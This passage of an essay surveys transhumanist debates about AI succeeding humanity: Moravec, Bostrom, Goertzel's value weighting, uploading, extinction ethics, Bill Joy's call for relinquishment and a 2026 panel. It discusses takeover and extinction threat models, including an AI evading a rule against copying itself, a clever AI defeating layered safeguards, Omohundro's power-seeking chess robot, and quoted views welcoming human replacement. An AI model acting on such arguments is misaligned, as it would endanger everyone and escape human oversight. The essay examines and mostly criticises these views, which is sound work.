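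Platt asked about the rights of people who didn't want any of this. Moravec answered, "They'll get used to it," and added that the market would give them a choice. They could buy a robot that cleans the house, then one that learns, then one that says it is conscious, and then one that is cleverer than they are. But even if people bought each robot freely, none of them would have chosen for robots to replace humanity, and people who never bought one would die with everyone else.

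It is also unclear how much of the inheritance would last. Moravec expected the machines in space to remain decent, because cheats would soon run out of partners in a society whose members live forever and forget nothing. He also thought Darwinian selection would determine which of their basic principles survived. Honesty might survive under those conditions, but a love of music might not unless it was useful.

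*Mind Children* horrified some readers. Platt reports that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought it as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Weizenbaum, who was born to Jewish parents and fled Nazi Germany in 1936, explained why in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Pörksen first published in German in 2000. He was worried about a picture of human beings that made replacing them with machines sound reasonable. He didn't think Moravec was a Nazi, and he expected such machines, if they were possible at all, to be many generations away. But the Nazis had portrayed Jews as vermin, which helped to legitimise murdering them, and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had called the brain a "meat machine". Weizenbaum pointed out that English uses "flesh" for something alive, whereas people can do whatever they want with meat. He thought such metaphors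 destroyed reverence for human beings and made their end seem bearable.

The comparison with Nazism is unfair to Moravec, who wanted nobody to suffer and hoped that many people would become machines themselves. But Weizenbaum had noticed that Moravec could treat the takeover as a happy ending because he thought of humanity as a body of information. Information survives if somebody copies it, even if the people who first held it die.

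### "People are not disposable"

Bostrom took a very different position in the *Transhumanist FAQ*, writing that people "are not disposable" and that it would be wrong to let them die unnecessarily to replace them with "better" ones. Transhumanists wanted to give human beings, including those not yet born, the option of becoming posthuman. Bostrom wrote that anyone who preferred to stay unenhanced should be free to do so, and that the ideal society might let them form independent communities that kept to traditional ways of life.

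The FAQ also rejects "speciesism", the view that someone's moral importance depends on their species. This is compatible with rejecting Moravec's position if individual persons are what matter. If everyone alive chose to become posthuman and had posthuman children, *Homo sapiens* would vanish without anyone losing their life, and Bostrom would have little to object to. But a machine that killed everyone would do a terrible wrong even if it created happier beings in their place.

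Bostrom took seriously the idea that a mind is a pattern of information that could run on a computer, but still held that nobody may discard people. This counts against part of Weizenbaum's argument, because it shows that the machine metaphor doesn't have to lead to contempt for human beings, though it may make contempt easier for those already inclined to it.

### Goertzel's three values

Respect for persons is harder to build into a goal for a superintelligence. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) looked for principles abstract enough to guide minds far beyond our own. He began with happiness, but worried that a superintelligence that maximised only happiness might turn the universe into one endless orgasm and leave no room for thought. He therefore added growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe.

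Goertzel called this combination Joyous Growth, and conceded that a universe run on this principle probably wouldn't keep the human race. Humans are "far from maximally happy", he wrote, and are "basically begging to be transcended". A superintelligence could follow the principle by painlessly killing unhappy or unproductive minds and replacing them with better ones.

Goertzel's remedy was to add choice as a third value, and he called the resulting principle Voluntary Joyous Growth. If people wanted to remain human, their wish would count, even if a superintelligence could make more joy and growth out of the matter they were using. But free choice for everyone was "not an absolute commandment", because one being's will can conflict with another's. Under his principle, the choice that leads to more happiness and growth in the universe should then prevail.

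Goertzel gave no formula, but he did say that the three values would need weights. The simplest way to combine them is to give each possible future a score:

$$S = w_H H + w_G G + w_C C$$

Here $H$, $G$ and $C$ are the amounts of happiness, growth and choice, and $w_H$, $w_G$ and $w_C$ are their weights. Suppose that, after weighting, leaving the Earth to people scores 10 for happiness, 10 for growth and 100 for choice, for a total of 120. If machines could use the same matter to score 60 for happiness and 70 for growth, their total would be higher, at 130, even if they scored 0 for choice. Doubling the weight on choice would raise the total for people to 220, but machines would overtake them again if they became twice as good at producing happiness and growth, which would raise their total to 260.

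No finite weight on people's choices can guarantee their safety if machines can keep improving, because the number of people is limited. The machines' own choices would presumably count too. If a billion artificial minds could live on the resources that support one village, then valuing choice might even be a reason to clear the village.

Goertzel considered a version in which choice came first, and happiness and growth mattered only when choices conflicted. He liked it less, partly because everyone might choose to play video games for eternity. This version wouldn't have protected people either. If a farmer wants to keep her field and an AI wants to build on it, their choices conflict, so the rule falls back on happiness and growth. The farmer needs a right to keep her field even if the AI could put the land to better use.

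He suspected that a rule as specific as "Don't kill humans" would disappear as an AI repeatedly rewrote itself. He thought an abstract principle had a better chance of surviving, and wanted to test this on simple self-modifying AIs. But an AI that doesn't want to kill humans would have the same reason to keep that goal, however specific, as Yudkowsky had for refusing his murder pill.

Goertzel wrote that nobody could easily guarantee that people would be able to go on living on Earth as they do now. Those who wanted to go ahead despite the risk could lie about it, ignore the wishes of the majority, or try to persuade people that the rewards were worth the danger, and he favoured persuasion. He saw beauty in a species recognising that its time was over and choosing to end itself gracefully, which he called the "Tao of Speciecide". He then admitted he was being deliberately outrageous and said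 he would never act against his own species. But he did think that leaving the universe a legacy of joy, growth and choice mattered far more than keeping the human race going for millions of years.

People might fare better in practice than his principle guarantees. Goertzel pointed out that the universe is very big, and that growth has to destroy things people care about only if no spare matter is left. That is a reason for hope, but it depends on the size of the universe. The principle itself would allow people to be sacrificed as soon as they were in the way.

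### Would an uploaded humanity have survived?

Moravec and Bostrom both thought that people might avoid being replaced by machines if they became machines themselves. In high school, Moravec suggested replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job, and asked at what point the person would stop being human. He later imagined a robot surgeon that simulates a patient's brain slice by slice, while the patient stays awake, until the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer.

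Whether the patient has survived depends on what makes someone the same person over time. According to Bostrom, many philosophers accept that you survive if your memories, values and emotional dispositions continue, and if your earlier self helps to cause your later self. If so, it hardly matters whether the thinking happens in a brain or on a chip, provided both are conscious. Other philosophers believe that a person is a living animal, in which case the surgeon has killed the patient and made a close copy.

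The same events could therefore amount to everyone becoming immortal or everyone dying. Suppose all eight billion people uploaded themselves by a method that destroyed their brains. If a person survives as long as their pattern continues, nobody has died, and humanity isn't extinct even though no human bodies remain, but if a person is a biological animal, everyone is dead. Asking the uploads wouldn't settle the question, because in either case they would remember being human and say they felt fine.

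This makes uploading an unusual risk. If an ordinary operation kills 20% of patients, about 80 out of 100 survive. But if there is a 20% chance that the philosophers who think people survive uploading are wrong, there is a 20% chance that it kills everyone who tries it. It would be wise for some people not to upload, however well the first uploads seemed to be doing.

Copies are a problem for the idea that only the pattern matters. If the scan left a woman's brain intact, she and her upload would both exist, and she would probably not agree to be killed just because the upload would survive. Bostrom asked which of several copies would own the original's property or be married to the original's spouse, and left the question open. Moravec told Platt that superintelligent machines might one day "resurrect us" by working out from physical traces what every person had been like, which raises the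 same problem. If the woman's upload isn't her, it is hard to see why a reconstruction made centuries after her death would be.

People might also change so slowly that nobody could say when the original person had gone. An upload that improved itself for 10,000 years might lose all its old memories and aims, even if it changed little on any single day. People change in a similar way, though less, between the ages of five and eighty, and we don't call that death. But if the upload also counts as surviving, survival may be worth less than people hope, because almost nothing they cared about would remain.

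Consent also matters. Humanity would go on as long as some people refused to upload and kept having children, so merging with machines could end it only if everyone agreed or if those who refused could no longer live. Moravec proposed that people who converted themselves into powerful robots give up their legal standing as humans, including their pensions, their votes and the right to live on Earth. In return they would receive enough money to set up a home in space. This would protect the people who stayed behind from dangerous neighbours for a time. But he also thought the machines in space might eventually consume those who stayed too long, and a person who uploads to escape that fate has not made a free choice. People who upload because they mistakenly expect to survive have not agreed to die, either.

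Some people in the AI industry already talk as though these questions were settled. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, describes a Silicon Valley dinner party where the host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically. He said they could upload their minds instead. Nobody yet knows how to do that, so a generation that stopped having children because it expected to upload could cause human extinction.

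### Is it the dying that matters, or what comes afterwards?

If everyone died and AIs replaced them, nearly all of us would call it bad, but we might disagree about why. In 2025 the philosopher Émile Torres divided views of human extinction into three groups. Torres distinguishes going extinct, which happens to living people, from being extinct, which is the state of the world after they are gone.

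People who hold an *equivalence view* think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. On this view, a disaster that kills everyone is the worst possible disaster because it has the most victims, and the absence of people afterward is not a further loss. Torres mostly agrees with this view.

Those who hold a *further-loss view* also count the loss of what could have come later. Derek Parfit argued that the difference between killing 99% of humanity and killing everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%. Some writers mainly regret the loss of future happy people, perhaps 10<sup>58</sup> of them if civilisation spread through the universe and ran minds on computers. Others would regret the end of art, friendship or the search for a complete theory of physics.

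*Pro-extinctionists* think the world would be better without people, because human life contains so much suffering or because people do so much harm to nature. Most of them condemn killing. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, thinks humanity should die out only by no longer having children.

Applied to replacement by AI, these views give quite different results:

| | AIs kill everyone and feel nothing themselves | AIs kill everyone and then flourish | People freely stop having children, and flourishing AIs take over |
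|---|---|---|---|
| **Equivalence** | Terrible | Just as terrible | Not bad |
| **Further-loss** | Terrible, and the lost future may be far worse than the deaths | Terrible, but the AIs may preserve much of the future's value | Perhaps no great loss, depending on what the AIs value |
| **Pro-extinctionist** | The killing is terrible, but the world afterwards is better if the AIs don't wreck it | The killing is terrible, and the rest depends on how much the AIs suffer or destroy | Good, if the AIs suffer little and do little damage |

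On the equivalence view, the quality of the successors doesn't change how bad the killing is. That seems right as far as the victims are concerned, since adopting a delightful child wouldn't excuse a murderer. Successors matter most to people with further-loss views, who may still disagree about which successors would be acceptable. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible could accept AIs with no interest in anything human, but someone who loves human music could not.

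Definitions can hide such disagreements. In a 2013 article, Bostrom used "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have used "human" to include any descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, even if they aren't biological. On definitions like these, AIs could kill every person on Earth without making humanity extinct. Two people could both say we must prevent human extinction even if one of them was trying to build AIs to replace us. Defining extinction as the death of all human beings is clearer, and we can then ask separately whether anything valuable would outlast it.

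### Would the successors be worth anything?

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on training machines by reward, has argued that AIs will inevitably succeed humans because no single authority can speak for all of humanity, researchers will eventually understand how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. He thinks people can choose to regard AIs as their offspring and be proud of them.

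Even if all of this is true, it doesn't show that people will die. Sutton counts humans who have enhanced themselves with AI among the possible successors, so his prediction could come true even if everyone alive today survives. Something can also be inevitable without being good. Torres objects to plans for creating artificial descendants, borrowing the term "digital eugenics" from the physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes building AGI.

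Matthew Barnett, who made the pessimistic forecast about wages, has a more careful argument for utilitarians who want to delay AI because extinction would destroy an enormous future. He points out that this future would be lost if an asteroid wiped out all complex life, but that AIs that killed or overpowered humanity might go on to build a civilisation across the galaxy. A utilitarian who wants to maximise well-being, and doesn't care which species enjoys it, can't assume that such a civilisation would be worthless. Barnett compares the change to one human generation dying and another replacing it, though he agrees that an AI takeover would be a disaster for everyone alive at the time.

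He is right that replacement differs from the asteroid, and that utilitarians need a further reason to treat them alike. One possible reason is that the successors might not be conscious. The mathematician Roger Penrose, who reviewed *Mind Children* in The New York Review of Books, complained that people who doubt that all thinking is computation risk seeming "unscientific". If their doubts are justified, AIs could build cities on a thousand planets with no one there to enjoy them. Barnett thinks complex preferences might be enough to make an AI matter morally. But few people think it matters morally whether a thermostat reaches its set temperature, and it is unclear whether more complex preferences matter if the AI feels nothing when they are satisfied or frustrated.

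Conscious AIs might also want things that aren't worth having. Some of Barnett's critics replied that human generations share genes and much of their culture, so people can expect their grandchildren to care about many of the same things as they do, but have less reason to expect this of AIs. Barnett answered that future AIs will learn from human data and might turn out better than people as easily as worse. He would rather suspend judgement than favour his own species.

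But suspending judgement doesn't make replacement a good bet. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AIs would be conscious and, if they were, a 50% chance that they would do something worthwhile with the universe. If a good AI future were worth as much as we could expect from a human one, and a bad one were worth nothing, replacement would preserve a quarter of the value on average. A good AI future would have to be worth four times as much as we could expect from a human one for replacement to be equally good. If the AIs might suffer terribly, it would have to be better still. These probabilities are only illustrations, and Barnett could choose higher ones. He could also point out that people have caused a great deal of suffering, for instance on factory farms.

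But humans and AIs could both survive, and even an impartial utilitarian has good reason to prefer that. An AI civilisation spread over many stars could leave people the Earth and lose only a tiny share of its resources. This would leave conscious, happy AIs almost as well off as if they had taken everything, and it would preserve eight billion conscious people in case the AIs turned out to feel nothing.

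## Did transhumanists of the 2000s think AGI should be built?

In April 2000, Bill Joy's *Wired* essay brought the question of whether to build AGI to a wide audience. Joy, who was not a transhumanist, wanted humanity to give up research that could lead to intelligent robots, along with dangerous work in genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom). Transhumanists rejected his proposal almost at once, but they disagreed about what to do instead.

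### Why Joy wanted to stop

The passages from Moravec and Kaczynski had frightened Joy, but his own argument was mainly about copying. A bomb explodes once, whereas a robot, microbe or molecular machine that copies itself can become many. If the number doubled every hour, one would become nearly 17 million in a day. Joy had worked on computer networks for much of 25 years and knew that runaway copying could bring down a network and could do far more damage in the physical world. His most extreme example came from the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, who had imagined tough artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and reduce all life to dust within days. Enthusiasts called this the "gray goo problem".

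Joy also worried that the new technologies would let a small group without a large laboratory do enormous harm. Building a nuclear weapon required rare materials and closely guarded information, but he feared that the new technologies would require only knowledge, which people can copy freely.

Joy's worry fits engineered viruses better than it fits AGI. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2003) expected the most powerful AIs to run on computers costing $5 billion, not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks, and concluded that they would belong to wealthy organisations. He was right about who would build the leading systems. Joy's worry becomes more relevant once a company has trained an AI, because the finished product is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy.

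Joy considered two ways to live with the danger. People could move into space, but most would have to stay behind, and the problems might follow those who left. People could also build shields, such as the immune system of tiny machines that Drexler had proposed to protect living things from hostile replicators, but Joy thought such a system might malfunction and attack living things itself. That left relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

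Joy's model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The United States had realised that these weapons were hard to invent but easy to copy, so inventing them would mostly help its enemies. Treaties followed in 1972 and 1993. Joy admitted that robotics would be harder to police, because the same research has civilian and military uses and companies expect to make a fortune from it. Inspectors would have to check computer networks as well as laboratories, and companies would have to give up some secrecy. Scientists would need something like the Hippocratic oath, and the courage to report colleagues who broke it.

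The precedent is weaker than Joy suggested. The 1972 convention on biological weapons did not provide for inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. The American decision may still have been wise. But the temptation to cheat would be greater with advanced AI, because a government that secretly developed it could also get rich from it, whereas a hidden stock of anthrax is only a weapon that a government will hardly dare to use.

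### More's reply

Max More, a philosopher, was president of the Extropy Institute, one of the first transhumanist organisations. He answered Joy within weeks in the institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), calling relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". He also sent the media and the Extropians mailing list a press release, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (More, 2000), which named Ray Kurzweil and the artist Natasha Vita-More among those who had joined him.

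It was obvious to Max More that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised them wealth, health and military strength. Governments had failed to stop the spread of even nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He thought a partial ban would be worse than none, because responsible people would obey it and leave the most powerful tools to people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He therefore wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster while also working on defences against them.

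This is a good argument about weapons that do what their owners want. If a hostile government had an obedient AGI, its neighbours would be safer with one of their own. But if nobody knows how to control an AGI, the disaster happens even if a responsible country builds the first one. More could reply that careful people are more likely to build a safe one, which is probably true provided they don't stop being careful to win the race.

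He acknowledged this danger and wanted more thought about how to limit "runaway independent superintelligent AI", though he remarked that AI seemed to get further away with every step towards it. His main answer was that people should absorb machine intelligence as it developed, through their organisations and through devices connected to their bodies. The machines would "become part of us", and there would be no "us-versus-them situation". He recommended the business strategy of "embrace and extend", and gave Microsoft as an example.

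Another problem with absorption is that the human's share of the thinking would shrink as the machine improved. Kurzweil, who also favoured absorption, assumed that computer power quadruples every 24 months. Suppose a woman connects her brain to a machine that does as much thinking as she does. If the machine improves at that rate and her brain stays the same, after ten years it will do 1,024 times as much thinking as her. She may still be in charge, but only if something other than her share of the thinking keeps her there. A company could also build the same machine without attaching a person to it. And people who refused the connection would face a new "them", the people who had accepted it.

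More and Joy disagreed about values as well as predictions. More argued that delay would mean more deaths from old age, but he also wrote that he would not necessarily accept relinquishment even if it improved humanity's chances of survival. He found "mere survival" inadequate, and valued the search for knowledge and the drive to overcome human limits. So even proof that AGI was very dangerous might not have changed More's mind. Many people would accept that risk for themselves, but More was also recommending it for those who would rather survive.

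### Kurzweil's smaller ban

Kurzweil had first alarmed Joy in a hotel bar, by talking about intelligent robots. He often defended Joy against critics who thought self-replicating machines were impossible, but the two differed over how much research to give up. In Kurzweil (2000), *Promise and Peril*, he argued that nobody could cancel nanotechnology, because it would come from engineers in every field making their parts smaller rather than from a single project. He thought a ban on the whole field would drive it underground, where terrorists might become the only experts.

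He proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, which would rule out particular designs and allow the rest of the field to continue. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, wanted nanotechnologists to promise not to build anything that could copy itself in the natural environment. The engineer Ralph Merkle had suggested machines that didn't contain the instructions for copying themselves. They would have to get the instructions from a secure central computer, whose operators could stop the copying by refusing to send them.

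Max More accepted this kind of restraint for those willing to practise it. It is much easier to defend than Joy's ban, because it gives up little that anyone needs. But Kurzweil's examples come from nanotechnology, and he gave none for AGI. The nearest equivalent would be a rule that no AI may copy or rewrite itself. That might work for a time, though Omohundro's chess robot would have a strong incentive to evade it.

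Kurzweil took some comfort from the history of computer viruses. When they first appeared, people feared that they would destroy computer networks, but defences improved, and he put the damage at less than a tenth of 1% of the benefit of computers. He expected people to respond far more vigorously to replicators that could kill. They probably would, but the makers of antivirus software learn from attacks that have already succeeded, and nobody would be left to learn from one that killed everyone.

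### Which invention should come first?

*The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003) gave something like the movement's official answer to Joy. Bostrom repeated the practical objections to a worldwide ban and added that the poorest people might accept more risk in return for technologies that could improve their lives. He did not rule out bans that could be verified and enforced, and noted that better surveillance or international cooperation might one day make more such bans possible.

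In the meantime, he proposed trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive, which he called differential technological development. For instance, he thought researchers should speed up vaccines and delay the means of making new plagues. Superintelligence was near the top of his list of technologies to speed up. He preferred it to arrive before dangerous nanotechnology because it could help people build defences against nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology could not help them defend against superintelligence. He therefore called superintelligence "especially worth promoting" in the same document in which he warned that a badly designed one could cause extinction.

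Bostrom reconciled the two with a test. Before switching on a superintelligence, its builders should have to give strong reasons for thinking that doing so was safer than anything else they could do. Even a fairly dangerous machine could pass if every alternative were more dangerous.

Waiting is one of the alternatives, and a little algebra shows when it would be better. Let $r_0$ be the chance that launching now kills everyone, and $r_1$ the smaller chance if the builders spend ten more years on safety. Let $d$ be the chance that something else, such as a nanotechnology war, kills everyone during those ten years. If a successful superintelligence would put an end to the other dangers, waiting is safer when

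$$d + (1-d)\,r_1 < r_0.$$

Suppose that ten years of work would reduce the risk of launching an AGI from 10% to 5%. Waiting is then safer if the chance of a different disaster in that time is below about 5.3%. Two people who agree completely about the AGI might therefore disagree about whether to launch it now, because the one who is more afraid of nanotechnology sees more danger in waiting.

Bostrom didn't specify who should judge the builders' case. A company that has spent billions on a machine can easily persuade itself that a rival's would be worse. If every company reasons like this, each may approve its own machine, and the most careless one will launch first.

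### Friendly AI before AGI

The Singularity Institute was more worried about superintelligence than most transhumanists were, but it still wanted somebody to build it. It wanted researchers to solve the problem of Friendly AI first, so that the machine's goals would include the good of humanity.

Yudkowsky insisted on this order because, according to Goertzel, he thought an AI able to rewrite itself would most likely go from roughly human to superhuman intelligence within hours or minutes. Nobody could correct its goals in that time, so the programmers had to get them right beforehand. If progress were slower, they would risk less by starting and learning from their mistakes.

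Yudkowsky did not expect governments to help much. Hibbard quotes the institute's *Creating Friendly AI* as predicting that any regulations Congress passed would be "completely unworkable". *Creating Friendly AI* relied instead on the most advanced projects attracting the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to make an AI friendly. But being good at building powerful machines is different from being good at making them safe, or even wanting to, and a brilliant researcher could be in as much of a hurry as a mediocre one.

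The programmers also needed to know what "friendly" meant. As Hibbard describes the design, the AI would study people closely enough to separate what they all share from what varies between them, and would work out a form of altruism from this. He pointed out that only a superintelligence could do this, so something else would have to guide the machine while it was still learning. The institute left that to "programmers", who might work for a company with its own aims.

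Goertzel doubted that the ideal was clear. Yudkowsky had distinguished being human from being humane, which includes compassion and the wish to be a better person but not, for example, tribal hatred. Goertzel wasn't sure he had fully understood the theory, so he criticised a similar one he called Humane AI. Programmers might ask people which human qualities they value and build those into the machine. But most people would choose belief in God, which Goertzel thought did more harm than good, and at many times in the past most would have approved of slavery. The programmers could instead ask what people would want if they were wiser, but they would then need a standard of wisdom that didn't come from those people.

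This is a difficulty for anyone who wants an AI to carry out humanity's wishes. It is less of one for someone who just wants people to survive, since Christians, atheists and even most slave owners agreed that humanity shouldn't die out. Goertzel's alternative had the same problem, since he admitted that joy, growth and choice suited modern American city dwellers better than many other people in the world.

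### AI Buddha and AI Big Brother

Goertzel agreed that it would be better to build AGI before some other technologies, because he trusted people with those technologies even less. He thought it might eventually become so easy to destroy all life that a moderately intelligent person could do it, and that sooner or later somebody would. He dismissed Joy's solution because most people wouldn't give up inventions they enjoyed, and the few who did wouldn't affect the rest. He thought changing human nature through drugs or genetic engineering might help, but it would require the cooperation of billions of people, while a small team could build an AGI without it.

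He saw two main options, which he called "AI Buddha" and "AI Big Brother".

An AI Buddha would keep improving itself under the principle of joy, growth and choice, and might change the universe beyond recognition. Goertzel found this more appealing but also riskier.

An AI Big Brother would do the opposite and keep things much as they are. It would be somewhat smarter than people, depend on them for its own survival, and have no wish to become smarter unless something like an alien invasion made it necessary. It would watch everywhere for anyone developing technologies that might destroy the world. Goertzel imagined that it might even scan people's brains to catch them thinking about self-improving AI, and alter the brains of researchers who refused to stop. In return, it could abolish disease and poverty, and people could live in small city-states of their choice, making music and doing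 mathematics for as long as they liked. Scientists could slowly continue researching more powerful minds if the AI and the vast majority of people gave permission.

He proposed to postpone the choice. Researchers would first build AIs below the human level as quickly and carefully as they could, see what happened to the goals of simple self-modifying machines, and explain the results to the public. If self-improving AGI looked too dangerous, they would build Big Brother. If the danger seemed acceptable compared with the other dangers, they would build AGI "as fast as possible" and teach it their ethics.

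This plan was more cautious than Goertzel's reputation might suggest, since the decision to go ahead would depend on evidence. Its weakness is that the evidence would come from machines much simpler than the one people were worried about. Goertzel conceded that such experiments would be "of limited value" for predicting what a vastly superior mind would do. He also thought an AI was unlikely to seize all the computing power in the universe unless somebody deliberately gave it a lust for power. But a few years later, Omohundro used the example of a chess robot to show how a machine might seek more computers simply to play better chess.

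Big Brother would not be an easy solution either. Goertzel was probably right that a machine's goals are easier to keep stable if it doesn't rewrite itself. But Big Brother's builders would have to give exactly the right goals to a mind cleverer than their own, along with more power over people than any dictator has had. Goertzel worried that a government or another powerful group would build it to serve its own interests. He hoped that an international team might do better, or that people and an AI might form a "global brain" that pooled everyone's thoughts, but he didn't know how likely either was.

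### Hibbard's case for regulation

Hibbard thought the Singularity Institute had overlooked the problem of politics. He expected corporations and governments to buy or seize researchers' ideas. A corporation would give its AI the goal of making profits, and a government would give its AI the goal of increasing the government's political and military power. The programmers' kindness would make little difference, because they would not be in charge. "History vividly teaches the danger of trusting the good intentions of individuals," he wrote.

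He wanted a broad public movement to force governments to regulate AI, as they regulate cars, household chemicals and pollution, with an agency to monitor projects and enforce the rules. When the institute asked for an enforceable regulation, he drafted one. He accused the institute's supporters of contempt for democracy and ordinary people, which reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

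Hibbard was more realistic than the institute about who would own the machines. However, he listed governments among the organisations that might misuse AI, and he was asking them to police everyone, including themselves. A democratic public might keep its own government honest, but it would have little influence over a foreign one. A regulator also needs to know what to require. Car inspectors can check brakes because engineers understand them, but a law requiring AIs to be friendly would achieve little until somebody worked out how to make them friendly. Regulation and research into Friendly AI were therefore less opposed than the tone of the argument suggested, since each would have made the other more useful.

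### Beyond the famous names

The people who answered Joy mostly argued about which AGI to build, who should build it, and what had to happen first. Even Hibbard, who wanted the strictest public control, offered his own design for a safe AI. Many of these arguments took place on mailing lists, where less famous transhumanists joined in.

Transhumanists seem to have disagreed in much the same way on SL4, Yudkowsky's mailing list for discussing the Singularity. Goertzel reported that a poster called Metaqualia was less concerned than others about the future of human life, that Philip Sutton wanted to preserve what already exists, and that Rafal Smigrodzki suggested looking for rules that the minds living under them would accept. Goertzel knew of no serious transhumanist thinker who would force people to remain human. Hibbard noticed that when list members discussed testimony before a committee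 of Congressman Brad Sherman's, some resisted regulation because they feared it would interfere with their research.

This is only weak evidence about transhumanists in general. Someone who thought nobody should ever build a superintelligence had little reason to join a list devoted to what one should be like. Goertzel and Hibbard were also taking part in the argument, and each reported the views he wanted to answer.

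The AI researcher Hugo de Garis expected whether to build godlike machines to become the most important question of all. He forecast a war between "Cosmists", who would want to build them, and "Terrans", who would fight to stop them. The forecast isn't absurd, because people who were sure that a machine would kill everyone might think even a terrible war worth fighting to prevent it, and compromise is hard when the choice is between building the machine and not building it. But almost nobody in the debate of the 2000s would have fitted neatly into either camp. Bostrom, for example, would have built a superintelligence that passed his test and opposed one that failed. People who set conditions can bargain over them, which makes war less likely as long as each side can check that the other is keeping its word.

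### The same people in 2026

Twenty-five years after Joy's essay, several of the old extropians met to debate these questions again. Vita-More (2025), in *AI and Human Change*, invited people to an unscripted conversation between "four longtime friends with different views": Yudkowsky, More, herself, and Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies long-term risks. Humanity+ hosted it online on 9 January 2026. Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur, introduced it, and Kurzweil contributed a short interview. A recording appeared on YouTube later that month.

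Yudkowsky now wants a worldwide halt. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), a report by a firmly pro-AI writer, describes him as a former evangelist for superintelligence who changed his mind "very radically". But he still holds the most important part of his old view, that people must know how to make a superintelligence friendly before they build it. In the early 2000s he hoped researchers would do this by designing a mind whose workings they understood. Companies instead built language models, which he calls "black boxes" because nobody can see in enough detail why they do what they do. He now regards Friendly AI as a failed project, and if his condition for building a superintelligence can't be met, it follows that nobody should build one.

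His opinion of the builders has changed too. An unsigned summary of the recording, Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), reports that he would not trust the people now working on AI to make it safe even if they could see exactly how it worked. That view is much closer to Hibbard's than to relying on the brightest researchers to sort things out.

More's position has changed less. At the panel, he stressed what humanity would lose by not building AGI, as he had in a 2023 article that contrasted existential risk with "existential opportunity". The futurist David Wood, who shares much of More's enthusiasm, complained that the article seemed to offer only two choices, to stop advanced AI out of fear or to hurry towards its benefits. In *The rise of AI*, Wood (2023) rejected that choice. The debate of the 2000s supports him, since it included at least half a dozen positions in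 between.

According to Stellar Moments, More also asked why AIs with different origins and training should all turn against people. Yudkowsky made a related point about a single AI when the panel discussed the paperclip maker, saying that giving it a thousand goals would not help people if none of the goals were friendly. Similarly, ten AIs with different goals, none of which wanted people to survive, would be no better for people than one such AI, unless the ten got in each other's way. But More's question is still a good one, because one powerful AI that cared about people would be enough to make a difference, and Yudkowsky has to explain why there wouldn't be any.

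Vita-More thinks that his argument treats a possible outcome as inevitable. *Human AI*, a page on her website, objects that images such as the paperclip maker assume rigid goals and leave out the feedback and oversight that shape real systems. At the panel she favoured giving some weight to what AIs themselves seem to want. Feedback can correct a machine's mistakes, but it works best while people can still tell what the machine is doing and stop it. Yudkowsky doubts people could do that with a superintelligence.

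Goertzel was not on the panel, though he joined Vita-More and Voss for a later discussion. He is still building AGI. In his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, he wrote that "the most important work isn't stopping AGI" but raising "our AGI mind children" well enough. One reader asked how he could be so confident, given that parents can't count on raising thankful human children. Most ungrateful children don't kill their parents, but an AGI could be much stronger than everyone on Earth put together.

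Sandberg took a position between Yudkowsky's and More's. He accepted that the risks are real and that nobody can prove a messy system perfectly safe, but he thought that several imperfect safeguards might be good enough. This is called the Swiss cheese model, because a hole in one slice usually has solid cheese behind it. If each of five safeguards stops 90% of dangerous failures, and they work independently, only one failure in 100,000 will get through. But even then, about ten in a million would get through, and one might be enough. The safeguards would also stop being independent if a clever AI looked for a way past all five at once, as it could. Stellar Moments reports that Sandberg conceded the safeguards would fail eventually, and asked whether people could add enough layers in the meantime.

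Vita-More asked Yudkowsky what he would do about countries that built a superintelligence anyway. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb the data centres of any country that broke the rules. Mindplex reports that he would count this as a success if humanity survived, even if it started a conventional war. Joy had hoped that inspectors and an oath would be enough. Yudkowsky's proposal deals more realistically with cheating. It also answers More's earlier objection that a ban would disarm only the responsible, because the responsible countries could still bomb those that broke it. But it depends on the United States and China giving up AI themselves, although they have the most to gain from it, and neither could safely bomb the other if it cheated.

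More's other old objection, that relinquishment would lead to authoritarian control, is harder to answer. Inspectors can find a giant data centre fairly easily. But Sandberg pointed out that AI needs less equipment as it becomes more efficient, so a ban would become harder to enforce every year. Inspectors who at first monitored a few hundred buildings under a treaty might eventually have to monitor everybody's computers, which would start to look like Goertzel's Big Brother.

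Even Yudkowsky doesn't seem to want the halt to last forever. Mindplex says he was sceptical of suggestions that people might keep up by merging with AI or using it to improve their own brains. But the other summary says he expressed "some hope" for making human beings more intelligent, perhaps by first copying people's minds into computers. A hundred extremely cautious uploads could slightly modify one of their number, check that she was still the same kind of person, and continue from there. He was hopeful because many humans start out friendly, and other people can tell whether a change has made them smarter without making them worse. If the summary is accurate, he would still accept superintelligence as long as enhanced people came first. But nobody yet knows how to upload a mind, so the halt might have to last for decades while computers keep getting cheaper.

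## Is delaying AGI worth the lives that delay costs?

A halt lasting decades would also lead to deaths. If AGI could cure ageing and disease, people who died during the halt might otherwise have lived for centuries.

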